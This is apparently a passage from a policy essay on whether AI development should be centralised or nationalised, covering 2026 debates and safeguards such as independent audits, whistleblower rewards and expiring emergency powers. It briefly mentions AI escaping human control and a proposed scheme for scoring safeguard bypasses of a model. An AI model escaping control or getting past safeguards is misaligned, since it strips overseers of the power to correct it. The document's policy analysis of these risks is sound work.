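If a single project halved each attempt's chance of success to 5% but attracted six attempts, the chance of theft would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, so the better defenses would have achieved almost nothing. With only three attempts, the chance of theft would fall to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the answer depends on how many attempts the project would attract.

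Forethought's best guess is that centralization is probably net bad because it concentrates power, but it is very uncertain. It says it could be wrong if the government can't secure several companies or regulate the race between them, if China lacks the chips to speed up, or if AI escaping human control is a larger danger than it assumes. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

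Forethought also denies that centralization is inevitable. Rising training costs favor fewer developers, but two can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. If one developer began to pull far ahead, a government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. A government that wants AI for national security can hire contractors, as it does for aircraft.

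Events since 2024 support that last point, because Washington has gained early access to models without merging any companies. They give less reason to hope that regulation will restrain the race, given how quickly Anthropic weakened its promise to delay dangerous work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is Aschenbrenner's favorite precedent, but it weakens his case for trusting the state's checks. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

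Some nationalisations have been easy to reverse. The American government took over the telephone system in August 1918 and returned it to its owners a year later, after raising prices. The owners were still there to take it back, and officials did not need to control the telephones to stay in office. A government that relied on a single AI project for its police, army and administration would have much more to lose by giving it up.

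### The 2026 debate over nationalisation

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in *The Business Times* for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Thierer attacked nationalisation in June. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna 2026) summarised Baig and Annett's case and replied to it in July. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

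Baig and Annett's first argument is about safety. Someone could use advanced AI to disrupt banks and power grids or to design a lethal pathogen. Nuclear technology also has both peaceful and destructive uses, and states control it. Ackerman goes further and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

Khanna answers that inspectors can guard uranium, while AI consists of code and knowledge that have already spread to millions of laptops. This is a good objection to nationalising AI in general, but a weaker one for the newest models, which only a few companies can train. Khanna concedes that the nuclear comparison partly holds for them. But if freely available models catch up within months, a state monopoly would delay the danger only that long. The comparison also supports Baig and Annett's case less than they want, because private companies own most American nuclear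 power plants under strict regulation.

Ackerman accuses Anthropic of thinking that a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people before regulators block its release. That is an uncharitable reading of a threshold for government action. SB 53 uses a similar number to define a catastrophic risk, and ordinary law still applies to smaller harms. Still, he has found a weakness in such rules, since a model that repeatedly did serious harm below the threshold might never trigger them.

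The second argument for nationalisation is about political power. Baig and Annett fear that a few companies will turn control of the economy into political influence, and they think public ownership would make this harder. Thierer replies that officials would then decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Both fears are reasonable. Nationalisation would leave no separate company to capture the state, but it would give the companies' power to the people who command the police.

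Baig and Annett also argue that the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data used to train the models. Thierer's answer, that the government can raise the money through broad-based taxes, is better because a tax gives the public income without giving officials control of the technology. A tax would work less well if the companies became powerful enough to avoid paying it.

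Khanna expects state-owned laboratories to be safer but slower and less capable. For anyone who fears that companies are moving too fast, slowness is an advantage, unless a less careful country takes the lead. His most useful point is that the case for nationalisation differs across the layers of the AI industry. It is strongest for frontier models, weaker for chips and data centers, and weakest for the thousands of small firms that build applications. He would rather the state acted as a referee, particularly in Singapore, which builds applications and depends on foreign investors.

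### Safeguards against both dangers

Some safeguards restrain both companies and officials, and a country could add them to almost any of these arrangements. All of these safeguards have failed at times, and the failures provide fairly useful lessons for designing them.

Having several developers protects customers and gives each company rivals who can expose its mistakes, but it protects less well against a government that can punish all of them. In June 2026, one administration limited the release of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it needed a formal order for only one of the companies. Independent developers are a much better safeguard when power over them is also divided.

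Divided authority works best when each side of a dispute can argue its case. Since 1978 American agencies have generally needed approval from a secret court to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The court's judges normally heard only from the government, and by the end of 2012 they had rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications, although they made officials change others. In the public case over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, a judge suspended one of the two designations within weeks. A court that reviews emergency orders about AI could have lawyers with security clearances argue against the government, as the secret court has done in some cases since 2015.

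The reliability of outside audits depends heavily on who pays for them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund instead of hiring their own evaluators.

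An auditor also needs a standard to apply. Anthropic says that American officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the government halted the model. Nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be to justify a halt. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Such a standard would limit both companies' excuses and officials' discretion, but it would be safer if the companies did not write it.

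Auditors inside the government need protection too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

Employees often know about misconduct before any auditor does. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied more than 200 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Most of the employees whose names became public said they were fired, forced out or given different duties. These findings suggest that legal protection from retaliation is not enough, and that rewards help.

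Nationalisation would make whistleblowing more dangerous, because secrecy laws would cover many more of the people who build AI. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained internally about a wasteful surveillance program and later spoke to a reporter. In 2010 he faced charges that could have brought 35 years in prison. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Employees of a national AI project would need a safe way to take classified evidence to Congress or a court.

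Expiry dates limit emergency powers only if someone other than the person using the powers must agree to renew them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have extended it every year since. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

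The surveillance law that the NSA used to justify collecting Americans' phone records would expire unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it several times with little change, but after Snowden's leaks, the 2015 deadline forced the debate that ended bulk collection. In 2020 the two houses failed to agree on another renewal, and the power lapsed. An order restricting an AI model could likewise expire after 30 days unless Congress or a court extended it. Lutnick's letter set no such limit on his power to reimpose the June restrictions.
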